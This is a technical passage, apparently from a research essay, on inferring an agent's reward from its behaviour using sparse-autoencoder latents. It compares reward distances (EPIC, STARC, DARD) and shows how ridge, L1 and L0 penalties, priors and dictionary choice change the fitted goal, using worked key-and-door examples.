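*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports another replication, in which the researchers also varied the training. When they placed coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level, the agent also handled coins placed anywhere else. A limited set of inputs that separated the two features was enough to change what the agent learned. An investigator has an easier task than a developer, because the investigator can watch a finished agent on a few levels with the coin elsewhere, without retraining it. But the investigator has to know which features to separate. With thousands of latents, they have to search for groups that coincide in the sample and then find texts on which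 the latents in a group differ.

### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Two investigators could compare their fitted rewards using a number that is zero when the rewards are equivalent and grows as they diverge. The ordinary distance between two lists of reward values doesn't behave this way. Skalse and colleagues point out that multiplying a reward by a large positive constant can move it arbitrarily far from the original without changing any preference, while a tiny reward and its negative are close together but rank policies in opposite orders.

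Their method, STARC, and Gleave and colleagues' method, EPIC, both compare rewards in three steps. They first canonicalise each reward, replacing it with a standard representative of the rewards that differ from it by shaping. They then normalise it by dividing by its size, and compare the results.

For an agent that chooses once, canonicalising a reward only requires subtracting its average. The key-and-door reward (1, 2, 3, 0) becomes (−0.5, 0.5, 1.5, −1.5), with a length of √5. The reward (1, 1, 2, 0), which counts items, becomes (0, 0, 1, −1), with a length of √2. After each is divided by its length, half the Euclidean distance between them is 0.16. On this scale, 0 means equivalent, 1 means opposite, and two uncorrelated rewards are 0.71 apart. The distance also equals √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between the two rewards.

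The result depends on how much weight each input gets. In the middle column below, "both" and "neither" each get 49% of the weight, and the other two outcomes each get 1%.

| Rewards compared | All four outcomes equally | 98% on "both" and "neither" | Only "both" and "neither" |
|---|---|---|---|
| true reward and item count | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0 |
| true reward and door feature alone | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0 |
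| true reward and key feature alone | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0 |
| key feature alone and door feature alone | 0.71 | 0.14 | 0 |

For a language model, the investigator again has to subtract each prompt's average reward from the rewards for its responses. Skipping this step can hide a complete disagreement. Suppose one reward function gives 10 and 11 to the two responses to an easy prompt, and 0 and 1 to the two responses to a hard prompt. Another gives 11 and 10 to the first pair, and 1 and 0 to the second. The correlation between the rewards is 0.98, because both are higher for the easy prompt. After subtracting the averages, it is −1, because the two functions rank each pair of responses in opposite orders. If the correlation of 0.89 that Beigi and colleagues reported is a correlation within prompts, it corresponds to a distance of 0.23.

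#### Agents that act over time

When the agent acts repeatedly, canonicalising takes more work. EPIC replaces r with

r(s, a, s′) + E[γ r(s′, A, S′) − r(s, A, S′) − γ r(S, A, S′)],

where S, S′ and A are states and an action that the investigator draws independently from fixed distributions. Raising the potential of a state changes the first term and the expectation by opposite amounts, so shaping cancels.

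In the two-state world with uniform distributions, the reward of 1 for being in state 1 becomes 0.45 for transitions that arrive in state 1 and −0.45 for all others. The reward of 0.9 for heading there becomes 0.45 for actions that do so and −0.45 for all others. EPIC then computes the correlation between the two transformed rewards over a chosen distribution of transitions, called the coverage distribution. If it contains only transitions that the original dynamics allow, heading for state 1 and arriving there coincide, and the distance is 0. If "move" has stopped working from state 0 and all four state-action pairs are equally likely, the distance is 0.46. If next states are drawn regardless of the action, so that the coverage distribution includes impossible transitions, the distance is 0.71.

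STARC uses the dynamics explicitly. One way to canonicalise is to fix any policy π, compute the expected discounted reward V^π(s) from each state, and take

r(s, a) − V^π(s) + γ E[V^π(s′)].

If π chooses actions at random, then under the original dynamics both rewards become (−0.45, 0.45, 0.45, −0.45), so the distance between them is 0. The entries are for staying in state 0, staying in state 1, moving from state 0 and moving from state 1, in that order. When "move" stops working from state 0, the reward for being in state 1 becomes (0, 0.82, 0, −0.82), the other reward is unchanged, and the distance is 0.38.

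Skalse and colleagues prove that a STARC distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the environment the same way. They also relate the distance to regret, which is the amount of one reward an agent loses by using the other to choose between policies. The largest possible regret, divided by the difference in reward between the best and worst policies, lies between two fixed multiples of the distance. EPIC has no such guarantee. It can give a positive distance to two rewards that rank all policies identically in every environment, and its regret bound is relative to the size of the reward, which can be very large even when the best and worst policies earn almost the same reward.

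STARC also did better than EPIC in experiments. Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states and four actions. The correlation between distance and regret was 0.78 for EPIC and 0.86 for the matching version of STARC.

EPIC's advantage is that an investigator can use it without knowing the dynamics of a future environment. Gleave and colleagues compare two rewards on a 3 × 3 grid that have the same best policy as long as every move succeeds. If the agent may slip, one of the rewards makes it worth accepting a small penalty to keep away from a cliff. The EPIC distance between the two is 0.27, so it detects a difference that behaviour on the reliable grid would not reveal. An investigator with a particular new environment in mind can instead compute a STARC distance using that environment's dynamics.

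Both methods discard scale. If the investigators know λ and want to predict how often the agent takes each action, they should skip the normalising step. Normalising is also risky when an agent is almost indifferent. With λ = 1, an agent with rewards of 0.01 and 0 for two actions takes the first action 50.25% of the time, and an agent with rewards of 0 and 0.01 takes it 49.75% of the time. The two agents behave almost identically, but the distance between their normalised rewards is 1.

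### Choosing the inputs for the comparison

The inputs on which the investigators observed the agent can be the worst ones for comparing rewards, though they are the most obvious choice. Gleave and colleagues tested this in a maze where an agent has to get around a wall to reach a goal. Their Mirage reward equals the true reward except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it is higher than at the goal. With transitions from an expert, the estimated EPIC distance between Mirage and the true reward was 0.00005, the same as between the true reward and itself. With transitions from an agent moving at random, it was 0.017. With a mixture of the two, it was 0.397, because the mixture often got around the wall and then strayed from the goal. Policies trained on Mirage had an average return of −30.4, compared with −5.2 for policies trained on the true reward.

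EPIC's regret bound shows why the expert's transitions are not enough. The bound is proportional to K, the largest ratio of how often an optimal policy for either reward makes a transition to how often that transition occurs in the coverage distribution. If one of these policies makes a transition that the coverage distribution omits, K is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

The same maze shows how a reward fitted to behaviour can fail. Gleave and colleagues trained two versions of adversarial IRL, a method that learns a reward and a policy together from demonstrations. The learned policies performed about as well as policies trained on the true reward, with returns of −5.4 and −5.1. When the researchers trained new policies from scratch on the finished rewards, the returns were −27.3 and −30.7. The rewards' EPIC distances from the true reward had already indicated a problem. They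 were between 0.40 and 0.93 under all three coverage distributions, compared with at most 0.10 for two rewards learned from labels or preferences.

*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues that EPIC's broad coverage means evaluating learned rewards outside their training distribution, where their values are inaccurate. Its alternative, DARD, canonicalises rewards using the environment's dynamics. Skalse and colleagues reply that impossible transitions can still influence DARD. In their counterexample, three states follow one another in a fixed cycle and both rewards are zero on every possible transition, yet the DARD distance between the two rewards is positive.

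This objection is serious for rewards built from latents. Far from the training texts, a latent may fire for reasons unrelated to its usual meaning, so two fitted rewards may disagree on inputs that nobody will encounter. For a language model, it is reasonable to compare the rewards on prompts from the situations the investigators want to make predictions about, with both the agent's usual responses and ones it rarely gives.

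In large environments, investigators have to use samples to estimate the distance, and the estimates can be far too high. Skalse and colleagues tested this on Reacher, a simulated task with an 11-dimensional state. They compared the true reward with four others, using a STARC distance that runs from 0 to 2.

| Reward compared with the true one | Estimated distance |
|---|---|
| the true reward with random shaping | 0.90 |
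| a reward with a second, less valuable target | 1.26 |
| a random reward | 1.38 |
| the true reward with its sign reversed | 1.71 |

The order is right, but the first distance should be 0. Skalse and colleagues think the estimate is too high because it sums absolute values, so every error adds to the distance. Two investigators who got an estimate of 0.90 could easily conclude that they had found different goals. They can check by using the same samples to estimate the distance between one of their rewards and a shaped copy of it. The true distance between those two is 0, so any distance they find is entirely estimation error.

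## Which fitting methods ignore the choice of basis

Premise 4 requires a basis-invariant fitting method. Given the same behaviour, such a method returns the same reward function for all sets of features with the same span, although the weights may differ. Only some standard methods have this property, and it matters most when the data leave part of the reward undetermined.

### Maximum likelihood and feature matching

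Maximum likelihood chooses the weights that make the observed choices most probable. An agent's choice probabilities depend only on its reward values, so for any invertible matrix M, weights w with features Φ have the same likelihood as weights M⁻¹w with features ΦM. If ŵ maximizes the likelihood with Φ, then M⁻¹ŵ maximizes it with ΦM, and both give the reward Φŵ. Redundant features don't change the fitted reward either, because the method in effect searches over the rewards in the span, regardless of how many weight vectors produce each one.

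Maximum causal entropy IRL, a widely used method for entropy-regularised agents, ignores the choice of basis. It finds the most random policy whose expected discounted feature totals equal the expert's. The total of each feature in B is a weighted sum of the totals in A, so a policy that matches the expert on all of A's features also matches on all of B's. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that, for a linear reward, this method is equivalent to maximum likelihood because the two problems have the same gradient.

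Neither method chooses between equally good fits. *A Regularization-Sharpness Tradeoff for Linear Interpolators* (2026) points out that a linear model with more parameters than data points has infinitely many maximum likelihood fits, so the investigator needs another criterion to choose one. This is the case when fitting 16,384 latents to 10,000 responses. The software will still return a single fit, and the rule it uses to select that fit may depend on the basis.

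### The best fit when the span lacks the true reward

Maximum likelihood remains basis-invariant even when no reward in the span is correct. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) describes maximum likelihood in maximum entropy IRL as a projection. With unlimited data, it selects the behaviour in the model family with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the expert's. Each reward in the span determines one behaviour in the family, so a change of basis changes the weights that describe each reward but not the set of behaviours.

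Suppose an agent wants a key or an open door but has no use for both, so its reward is (1, 2, 0, 0). Dictionaries A and B can express only rewards in which the values of the two items add. With λ = 1, the agent has the key in 31% of its choices and the open door in 69%. The additive reward that reproduces these percentages is (−0.81, 0.81, 0, 0), with weights (−0.81, 0.81) in A and (−1.63, 0.81) in B. Both investigators conclude that the agent dislikes keys and predict that it would take a key over nothing 31% of the time, but it would do so 73% of the time.

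Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour formulate IRL without likelihood, as a search for the reward under which the expert falls least short of the best achievable total. If the candidate rewards don't include the true one, the search still returns the candidate that minimizes this shortfall. This criterion also depends only on reward values, so it is basis-invariant as long as the candidates are the whole span of the features.

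### Ridge penalties

Fitting with a ridge penalty maximises the log-likelihood minus a multiple of the sum of squared weights. The fitted weights are also the most probable weights given the data, under a prior that makes the weights independent and normal with mean zero and the same variance.

*Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance* (Ng, 2004) proves that logistic regression with a ridge penalty is rotationally invariant, meaning that rotating all the inputs, in training and in testing, leaves its predictions unchanged. Rotating the weights along with the features preserves both the likelihood and the sum of the squared weights, so the best weights rotate too. The proof doesn't apply to rescaling a feature or adding one feature to another, because adjusting the weights to match changes the sum of their squares.

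Suppose an investigator has seen the key-and-door agent choose only between "both" and "neither", and has learned that r(both) − r(neither) = 3. As the ridge penalty goes to zero, the fit approaches the shortest weight vector that satisfies this equation. The last column of the table gives the predicted chance, with λ = 1, that the agent takes the key when choosing between the key alone and the door alone.

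| Features | Weights | Fitted reward | Chance of taking the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1.5, 1.5) | (1.5, 1.5, 3, 0) | 50% |
| A, turned by 45 degrees | (2.12, 0) | (1.5, 1.5, 3, 0) | 50% |
| B | (0.6, 1.2) | (1.8, 1.2, 3, 0) | 65% |
| A, with the key feature doubled | (1.2, 0.6) | (2.4, 0.6, 3, 0) | 86% |
| A, with the key feature listed twice | (1, 1, 1) | (2, 1, 3, 0) | 73% |

The agent actually takes the key 27% of the time. All five feature sets have the same span and are fitted to the same data, so the penalty alone causes the disagreement. A doubled feature needs only half the weight to contribute the same reward, so it incurs a smaller penalty.

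Listing a feature twice has a similar effect, since two small weights incur a smaller penalty than one large one. *Fitting very flexible models* (2021) describes a large-scale version, in which giving some features more weight leads to the same prior over functions as randomly drawing more features of the same kind. An investigator whose dictionary has many overlapping latents for one topic therefore favours rewards that depend on that topic, perhaps without intending to.

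Standardising each latent to unit variance stops the fit from depending on the latents' scale, but the fit still depends on how features are combined. If the four outcomes count equally, ridge on the standardised features of B gives (2, 1, 3, 0), while ridge on the standardised features of A still gives (1.5, 1.5, 3, 0).

### Limits on the size of the weights

Abbeel and Ng guess a reward by looking for a weight vector of length at most 1 under which the expert outperforms every policy found so far by the largest possible margin. They then compute the best policy for that reward, add it to the collection and repeat until the margin is small. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show what such a limit does in general. Let μ and μᴱ list how often the learner and the expert visit each state-action pair, with later visits discounted. The largest advantage that a permitted reward can give the expert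 over the learner is

max Φw·(μᴱ − μ) over ‖w‖ ≤ 1 = ‖Φᵀ(μ − μᴱ)‖∗.

The vector Φᵀ(μ − μᴱ) contains the differences in average feature values, and the star denotes the dual norm, which depends on how the investigator measures the size of w. If the limit is on the length of w, the dual norm is the ordinary length of that vector. If the limit is on the sum of the absolute weights, the dual norm is the largest single difference, which Syed and colleagues used in 2008.

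If the learner can match the expert exactly, the distance is zero in every basis. Otherwise, the basis can determine which of two policies is closer to the expert. Suppose one policy has the key 0.3 too often, the other has the door open 0.4 too often, and both are otherwise correct. Measured by length, the first policy is closer in A (0.30 versus 0.40), but the second is closer in B (0.40 versus 0.42) and when the key feature is doubled (0.40 versus 0.60).

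The intermediate reward guesses also depend on the basis. In a simpler version of their algorithm, Abbeel and Ng set the weights equal to the expert's average feature values minus those of a mixture of the policies found so far. If the expert always takes both items and the starting policy always takes neither, the first guess is (1, 1, 2, 0) in A, (3, 2, 5, 0) in B and (4, 1, 5, 0) with the doubled key. These rewards have the same proportions as the ridge fits. This dependence is a reason not to read the weights as the agent's goal, though it isn't a flaw in a method that aims only to match the expert's performance.

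### Stopping gradient descent early

Stopping the optimisation before it converges may make a fit depend on the basis, even with no added penalty. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) treats a fit that stops where the loss has a nonzero gradient as the exact solution of a penalised problem, in which the penalty's gradient cancels the loss gradient. For gradient descent from zero weights, the implied penalty resembles ridge.

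This can happen even when the data determine the reward. Suppose the agent has reward (1, 2, 3, 0) and the investigator observes unlimited choices among all four outcomes. With zero weights, the model predicts each item half the time, but the agent has the key 73% of the time and the open door 88%. The gradient in A is the difference, (0.23, 0.38), and a step of size 1 gives the reward (0.23, 0.38, 0.61, 0). In B, the second feature counts both items, so the gradient is (0.23, 0.61) and the same step gives the reward (0.84, 0.61, 1.45, 0). An investigator who stopped here with B would wrongly conclude that the agent prefers the key to the open door. Both fits reach the correct reward if the optimisation continues.

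Newton's method avoids the problem because it multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the matrix of second derivatives. A change of basis alters both, and the effects on the fitted reward cancel. The method's first step gives (0.92, 1.52, 2.45, 0) with both dictionaries.

### Priors over weights and priors over rewards

Bayesian IRL combines a prior over rewards with the likelihood of the observed behaviour to obtain a posterior, P(r|data) ∝ P(data|r)P(r). *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines the prior directly on reward functions, as a joint distribution over the rewards of any set of state-action pairs. Investigators who use the same such prior get the same posterior, whatever features they use to describe it.

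Researchers often put the prior on the weights. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes the usual algorithm, which proposes feature weights at random, solves the decision problem for each proposal to find its likelihood, and builds a sample from the posterior. The researcher then reports the mean or the most probable weights. The paper lists uniform, Gaussian and Beta distributions as possible priors.

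Each of these priors implies a prior over rewards that depends on the features. If the weights are normal with mean zero and covariance W, the rewards are normal with covariance

K = ΦWΦᵀ.

With independent weights of variance 1, the rewards for the key alone and the door alone in A are uncorrelated, and each has a standard deviation of 1. In B, the key's reward is the sum of both weights, so its standard deviation is 1.41 and its correlation with the door's reward is 0.71. Doubling the key feature in A raises the standard deviation of the key's reward to 2. When the two rewards add up to 3 in the data, the reward that was more uncertain beforehand gets more of the total in the posterior. The posterior means equal the ridge fits in the table.

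A uniform prior over all weight vectors is basis-invariant, because changing basis with an invertible matrix only multiplies the prior by a constant. Limiting the weights to a bounded range removes this invariance. Suppose two investigators, one using A and the other B, both allow only weights between 0 and 3. The agent's reward is allowed in A, where its weights are (1, 2), but excluded in B, where they are (−1, 2). Without negative weights in B, the key is always worth at least as much as the door, and no amount of data can correct this.

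*Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a survey, reports a separate problem, raised by Choi and Kim, with using the posterior mean as the summary. The mean averages over many rewards that do not fit the expert's behaviour, so the best policy for the mean reward can itself be inconsistent with that behaviour. A change of basis does not affect this problem, because the average weights give the average reward in every basis.

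### Penalising the reward function

One remedy is to transform the prior along with the features. If A's weights have covariance W, the weights for ΦM should have covariance M⁻¹W(M⁻¹)ᵀ, which leaves K unchanged. If B's weights are v₁ and v₂, this replaces the sum of their squares with (v₁ + v₂)² + v₂², and the fit becomes (1.5, 1.5, 3, 0). But the investigators then have to agree whose dictionary supplies the original prior, and nothing about A makes independent weights more plausible there than in B.

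They can avoid that decision by penalising the rewards themselves. The sum of squared rewards over a list of inputs is wᵀΦᵀΦw = ‖Φw‖², which is the same in every basis. Both investigators will therefore find the same minimum over the four outcomes, (1.5, 1.5, 3, 0), among the rewards Φw that satisfy r(both) − r(neither) = 3. Ordinary ridge in A gives the same rewards only because A's two features are symmetric.

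The corresponding prior is called Zellner's g-prior. *A rigorous introduction to linear models* (2021) derives it from the requirement that replacing the regressors X with XP should not change the posterior. A prior covariance of gσ²(XᵀX)⁻¹ satisfies this requirement, where σ² is the noise variance and g sets the strength of the prior. In linear regression with a prior mean of zero, this prior multiplies the least-squares estimate by g/(g + 1), so g = 9 shrinks every fitted value by 10%. According to *Regularization in regression* (2010), a main attraction of the prior is that the experimenter has to specify only the scale g.

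Choice data require a different matrix in place of XᵀX. *Mixtures of g-priors in Generalized Linear Models* (2015) uses the information matrix at the maximum likelihood fit, which measures how precisely the data determine each combination of weights. The paper shows that, with this matrix, changing the units of the predictors makes no difference.

A middle option is to divide the features into blocks and give each block its own g. *Block Hyper-g Priors in Bayesian Regression* (2014) proves that invertible changes of basis within a block leave inference unchanged. Changes that mix blocks can still alter the fit. Putting stable and unstable latents in separate blocks could suit two sparse autoencoders that share their stable latents, if the unstable latents of one are weighted sums of the unstable latents of the other.

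#### Redundant dictionaries

When features are redundant, a penalty on the reward function alone leaves the weights undetermined, while a penalty on the weights also changes the reward. In *On learning functions over biological sequence space*, Petti, Martí-Gómez and colleagues (2026) separate these effects by adding a penalty on the function to one that is zero exactly when the weights obey a chosen convention. Their theorem gives a penalty that produces both the prior and the convention, for every normal prior over functions and every linear convention.

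The construction works for dictionary C. Adding the square of the third weight to the sum of squared rewards gives fitted weights of (1.5, 1.5, 0), and adding the square of the door weight instead gives (0, 0, 1.5). The reward is (1.5, 1.5, 3, 0) in both cases. An investigator can also fit the function first and choose the convention afterwards, and Martí-Gómez and colleagues recommend keeping these two tasks separate.

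#### Which inputs to penalise

The g-prior usually takes XᵀX from the observed data. In the key-and-door example this matrix would have no inverse, because the two features coincide on "both" and "neither", so the investigator has to include inputs on which nobody has observed the agent.

That choice affects the answer. If the door-only outcome counts three times as much as the other outcomes in the sum of squares, the fit changes from (1.5, 1.5, 3, 0) to (2.25, 0.75, 3, 0), which is almost as large a change as doubling the key feature caused. Still, investigators with different dictionaries can agree on a list of texts more easily than on a basis.

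Researchers who penalise functions in other fields must also choose the points at which to evaluate the penalty. *Function-Space Regularization in Neural Networks* (2023) proposes penalising a network's function directly instead of its parameters. *Function-Space Priors for Bayesian Neural ODEs with Application to Vessel Trajectory Prediction* (2026) evaluates such a penalty at a finite set of points, which should represent the region that ships typically visit. For a fitted reward, the points should cover the situations in which the investigators want to predict the agent's behaviour.

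### When data make the prior irrelevant

The log-likelihood grows with the number of observations, but the penalty stays fixed. The table shows ridge fits with a unit-variance prior when the agent chooses among all four outcomes and the observed frequencies equal its true probabilities. Each entry gives the rewards for the key alone and the door alone, whose correct values are 1 and 2.

| Choices observed | A | B | A, with the key feature doubled |
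|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.68, 1.17 | 1.05, 1.14 | 0.89, 1.17 |
| 1,000 | 0.99, 1.98 | 1.00, 1.97 | 1.00, 1.98 |

After 1,000 choices, the choice of basis hardly affects the fit. But if the agent only chooses between "both" and "neither", the three fits differ as much after a million choices as they do in the earlier table. The prior's influence fades only if the behaviour identifies the reward within the span and the prior does not exclude that reward. It fades slowly for rare latents and for directions close to a shaping function.

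Basis invariance has a disadvantage when data are scarce. Every basis-invariant method is also rotationally invariant, and Ng proves that for any rotationally invariant method there is a classification problem in which a single feature determines the label but the number of examples needed grows at least in proportion to the number of features. In his experiments with one relevant feature and 100 training examples, the error rate of ridge-penalised regression rapidly approached 50% as he increased the number of features towards 1,000, while a penalty on the sum of absolute weights kept it low. Ng's proof also covers g-priors and function penalties, because an investigator who treats every basis alike cannot use the belief that only a few of the listed features matter.

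## How a sparsity prior makes the choice of basis matter

An investigator who expects an agent to value only a few things can look for a reward with few nonzero weights. Such a reward is easier to read, and fitting it may take far less data. But the number of nonzero weights depends on the basis. The reward (1, 1, 2, 0), which counts items, has the weights (1, 1) in dictionary A and (0, 1) in dictionary B, so it is sparse only in B.

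### Sparse penalties and priors

The L0 penalty is the number of nonzero weights, and the L1 penalty is the sum of their absolute values. Minimising L0 is intractable for large dictionaries, so researchers often minimise L1 instead, which is a linear program when the fit must be exact.

Each penalty has related Bayesian priors. A Laplace prior gives each weight a density proportional to exp(−|w|/b), and the most probable weights under it are those of an L1 fit. This prior gives no probability to a weight of exactly zero, so zeros appear only when the investigator reports the most probable weights. A spike-and-slab prior gives zero a positive probability (the spike) and spreads the rest over other values (the slab).

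Very few changes of basis preserve these penalties. If the new features are ΦM, the weights w become M⁻¹w. To preserve L0 for every reward, M⁻¹ must turn each vector with one nonzero weight into another such vector, so each of its columns has a single nonzero entry. M can therefore only reorder the features, reverse their signs or rescale them. Hillar and Sommer (2011) prove in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* that the same restriction holds even if M⁻¹ only has to map vectors with at most k nonzero entries to vectors with at most k nonzero entries, for a single value of k below the number of features.

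Rescaling a feature also changes the L1 penalty, because a doubled feature needs only half the weight. The same is true of the Laplace prior if every weight has the same scale b, and of the spike-and-slab prior if every weight has the same normal slab. None of these penalties is invariant to rotations of the features, though a ridge penalty is.

### When the data fix the reward

Suppose unlimited choices among all four outcomes have fixed the reward as (1, 2, 3, 0). In dictionary C, whose features are φ₁, φ₂ and φ₁ + φ₂, three weight vectors with two nonzero weights produce this reward: (1, 2, 0), (0, 1, 1) and (−1, 0, 2). No single feature can produce it, so the three tie under L0. Their absolute weights sum to 3, 2 and 3, so L1 selects (0, 1, 1). The key's feature, φ₁, then has weight zero, even though the agent values the key at 1.

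This choice affects only the description, and it depends on how the features are scaled. If we divide the third feature by 3, its weight has to triple, and L1 picks (1, 2, 0) instead.

A sparse description can be unique even in a redundant dictionary. *Exact reconstruction of gene regulatory networks using compressive sensing* gives a standard condition: if every 2s columns of the matrix are linearly independent, a description with s or fewer features is the only one that sparse. Any two columns of C are independent, so the item count has only one description with a single feature. The condition fails for s = 2 because it requires every four columns to be independent, and the columns of C span only two dimensions.

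Minimizing the L1 norm may still not give the sparsest description. If the third feature of C is divided by 3, the item count can be described by that feature alone with weight 3, but weights of 1 on the key and the door have a smaller L1 norm, 2 instead of 3. *Optimally sparse representation in general (nonorthogonal) dictionaries via ℓ1 minimization* (Donoho and Elad, 2003) analyses when L1 minimization can find the sparsest description. *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals* (Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad, 2009) reviews easily checked conditions under which efficient methods find it.

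With limited data, an L1 penalty makes the fitted reward, as well as its description, depend on the dictionary. Suppose the observed frequencies equal the agent's true probabilities, and the investigator subtracts the sum of absolute weights from the log-likelihood. After 10 choices, the fitted values of the key alone and the door alone are 0.54 and 1.27 in A, but both are 1.13 in B. This exact tie lasts for about 20 choices because B can represent equal values with its second feature alone. After 1,000 choices, the fitted values are 0.99 and 1.99 in A and 1.01 and 1.98 in B, close to the true values of 1 and 2.

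### When the data leave the reward open

If the agent chooses only between "both" and "neither", as in the ridge example, the investigator learns only that r(both) − r(neither) = 3, and the penalty determines which goal is inferred. The table shows the rewards with the smallest penalty. It also shows the probability, under the L1 fit with λ = 1, that the agent takes the key when choosing between the key alone and the door alone. The agent in fact takes the key in 27% of these choices.

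| Features | L1 reward | Chance of taking the key | L0 rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (v, 3 − v, 3, 0) for any v from 0 to 3 | 5% to 95% | (3, 0, 3, 0) or (0, 3, 3, 0) |
| A, with the key feature doubled | (3, 0, 3, 0) | 95% | the same two |
| A, with the door feature doubled | (0, 3, 3, 0) | 5% | the same two |
| A, turned by 45 degrees | (1.5, 1.5, 3, 0) | 50% | (1.5, 1.5, 3, 0) |
| B | (1.5, 1.5, 3, 0) | 50% | (3, 0, 3, 0) or (1.5, 1.5, 3, 0) |

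L1 puts all the weight on the feature that differs most between the two observed outcomes. In A, the key and door features differ equally, so any split of the weight between them has the same L1 penalty. Making the key feature 1% larger changes the L1 fit to (3, 0, 3, 0), but moves the ridge fit only from (1.5, 1.5, 3, 0) to (1.51, 1.49, 3, 0). Listing the key feature twice changed the ridge fit but makes no difference under L1, because two weights of 1.5 have the same penalty as one weight of 3.

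The doubling does not change the L0 penalty, but minimizing that penalty does not select the agent's actual reward in any of these bases, because a reward with one nonzero weight always has a lower penalty and the data do not rule it out.

Latents that nearly coincide on the sampled texts are like the key and the door. Zou warns in *Regularization and Variable Selection via the Elastic Net* that the lasso (linear regression with an L1 penalty) may give unsatisfactory results when predictors greatly outnumber observations or are highly correlated. An investigator who fits thousands of overlapping latents to a few thousand responses has both problems.

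The investigator also has to choose a scale for the latents. Two common rules are to give every decoder vector length 1 and to give every latent unit variance. Suppose one latent equals 1 on half of all tokens, another equals 1 on 0.2% of them, and both are otherwise 0. Scaling to unit variance multiplies the first latent's values by 2 and the second's by about 22. An L1 fit on the rescaled latents is therefore much more likely to explain behaviour by rare properties of the text than a fit on the original ones.

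#### What a posterior adds

A full posterior can show ambiguity that a single fit does not. With a Laplace prior in A (b = 1), the posterior gives 75% probability to rewards in which the key and the door are each worth between 0 and 3, and it is flat over that range.

A spike-and-slab prior leads to more definite conclusions. Suppose each weight is nonzero with probability 10%, and the nonzero weights are normal with mean zero and standard deviation 3. In A, the posterior probability is 48% that only the key matters, 48% that only the door matters, and 5% that both do. In B, it is 56% that only the key matters and 40% that the key and the door are worth exactly the same. The two investigators have the same data, span and prior settings. Yet the first is about 95% sure that one of the two items is worthless, and gives zero probability to their being equally valuable, which the second thinks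 quite likely.

### What sparsity saves in data

A sparsity prior makes the fit depend on the basis, but an investigator who has the right basis needs much less data. Ng considers a problem with n features, a few of which are enough to predict the labels well. He proves that logistic regression with an L1 penalty does almost as well as the best fit on those few. The number of examples it needs grows only logarithmically with n, and polynomially with the number of relevant features, the size of their weights and the accuracy required. The method fits the weights under a series of limits on the sum of their absolute values and keeps the limit whose fit predicts best on held-out examples.

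The result applies directly to an agent that chooses once between two responses. The probability of the first response is 1/(1 + exp(−w·δ/λ)), where δ lists the differences between the two responses' features, and this is the formula for logistic regression. (Ng's theorem assumes that these inputs are bounded.)

Rotationally invariant methods cannot match this. Ng's proof starts from the known result that, for any learning method, there is a distribution of inputs and a linear rule for labelling them on which the method needs a number of examples at least proportional to n. If we take such a problem for a rotationally invariant method and rotate the inputs so that the labels depend only on the first coordinate, the problem becomes very sparse, and a method that can use sparsity may solve it quickly. But the rotationally invariant method makes the same predictions before and after the rotation,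 so it still needs as many examples as before. This bound is for the worst case, and such a method may do well on easier inputs.

Going from 768 to 16,384 features multiplies n by about 21 but raises its logarithm by only 46%. In Ng's experiments, the L1 penalty was also clearly better both with three relevant features and when every feature mattered but each had half the weight of the one before. So the goal doesn't have to be exactly sparse, as long as a few features account for most of it.

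The benefit of a sparsity prior disappears in a basis where the true weights are not sparse. Suppose the true weight vector has a weight of 10 on one of 1,024 features and zeros elsewhere. A rotation can turn it into 1,024 weights of about 0.31 each. The length of the vector is still 10, but the sum of the absolute weights rises from 10 to 320. The rotated features have the same span and can express the same reward, but the assumption that few of them matter is false.

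A sparsity prior therefore assumes that the agent values few things and that those things are close to individual features in this dictionary. Held-out behaviour can partly test this assumption. If sparse fits in one basis predict new choices much better than sparse fits in another, that is a reason to prefer the first basis. But the held-out choices have to include cases that separate the candidate features, because more choices between "both" and "neither" would never favour any row of the table over another.

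### The uniqueness theorems for sparse coding

The best argument for trusting a learned basis is that sparse data may have only one good dictionary. Suppose every activation vector h is exactly a weighted sum of at most k columns of an unknown matrix D. Suppose also that D satisfies the spark condition, which means that two different sets of latent activations with at most k nonzero entries never produce the same h. Hillar and Sommer prove that, with enough sufficiently varied samples, any dictionary of the same size that reconstructs the data with at most k active latents per input equals D up to the order and scale of its columns. The latent activations are then also the same up to order and scale.

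If k = 1, every sample lies along a single column, so the samples show the columns directly. If k = 2, the samples that use features 1 and 2 fill one plane, and those that use features 1 and 3 fill another. The two planes meet in a line, which is the direction of feature 1. The samples must be varied for this to work. If features 1 and 2 only ever occur together, we can find their plane but not their directions within it, because many pairs of vectors in the plane fit the samples equally well. *Position* (2025), which argues that researchers should prioritize consistent autoencoder features, names the same two requirements, a suitable dictionary and sufficiently diverse activations.

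Reordering or rescaling the latents does not change an L0 penalty. If two autoencoders met the theorem's conditions, two investigators who each used one of them with an L0 penalty would search the same set of rewards and favor the same ones, even if they had never compared dictionaries. With an L1 penalty, they would also have to scale the latents by the same rule.

#### How far real autoencoders meet the conditions

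Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, show that almost every matrix satisfies the spark condition if the activation vector has at least 2k coordinates. Activation vectors in GPT-2 small have 768 coordinates, and an autoencoder with K = 64 needs only 128. This doesn't guarantee that a learned dictionary satisfies the condition, because learned dictionaries aren't random matrices, and checking the condition for a particular matrix is NP-hard.

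The guarantee for randomly drawn samples requires k + 1 samples from every possible set of k features. For 16,384 features and k = 64, that is more than 10¹⁸² samples, far more than anyone could collect. This number is sufficient but not necessary, and Hillar and Sommer note that sparse coding needs less data in computer experiments. Garfinkle and Hillar's result requires far fewer sets of features, but a huge number of samples from each.

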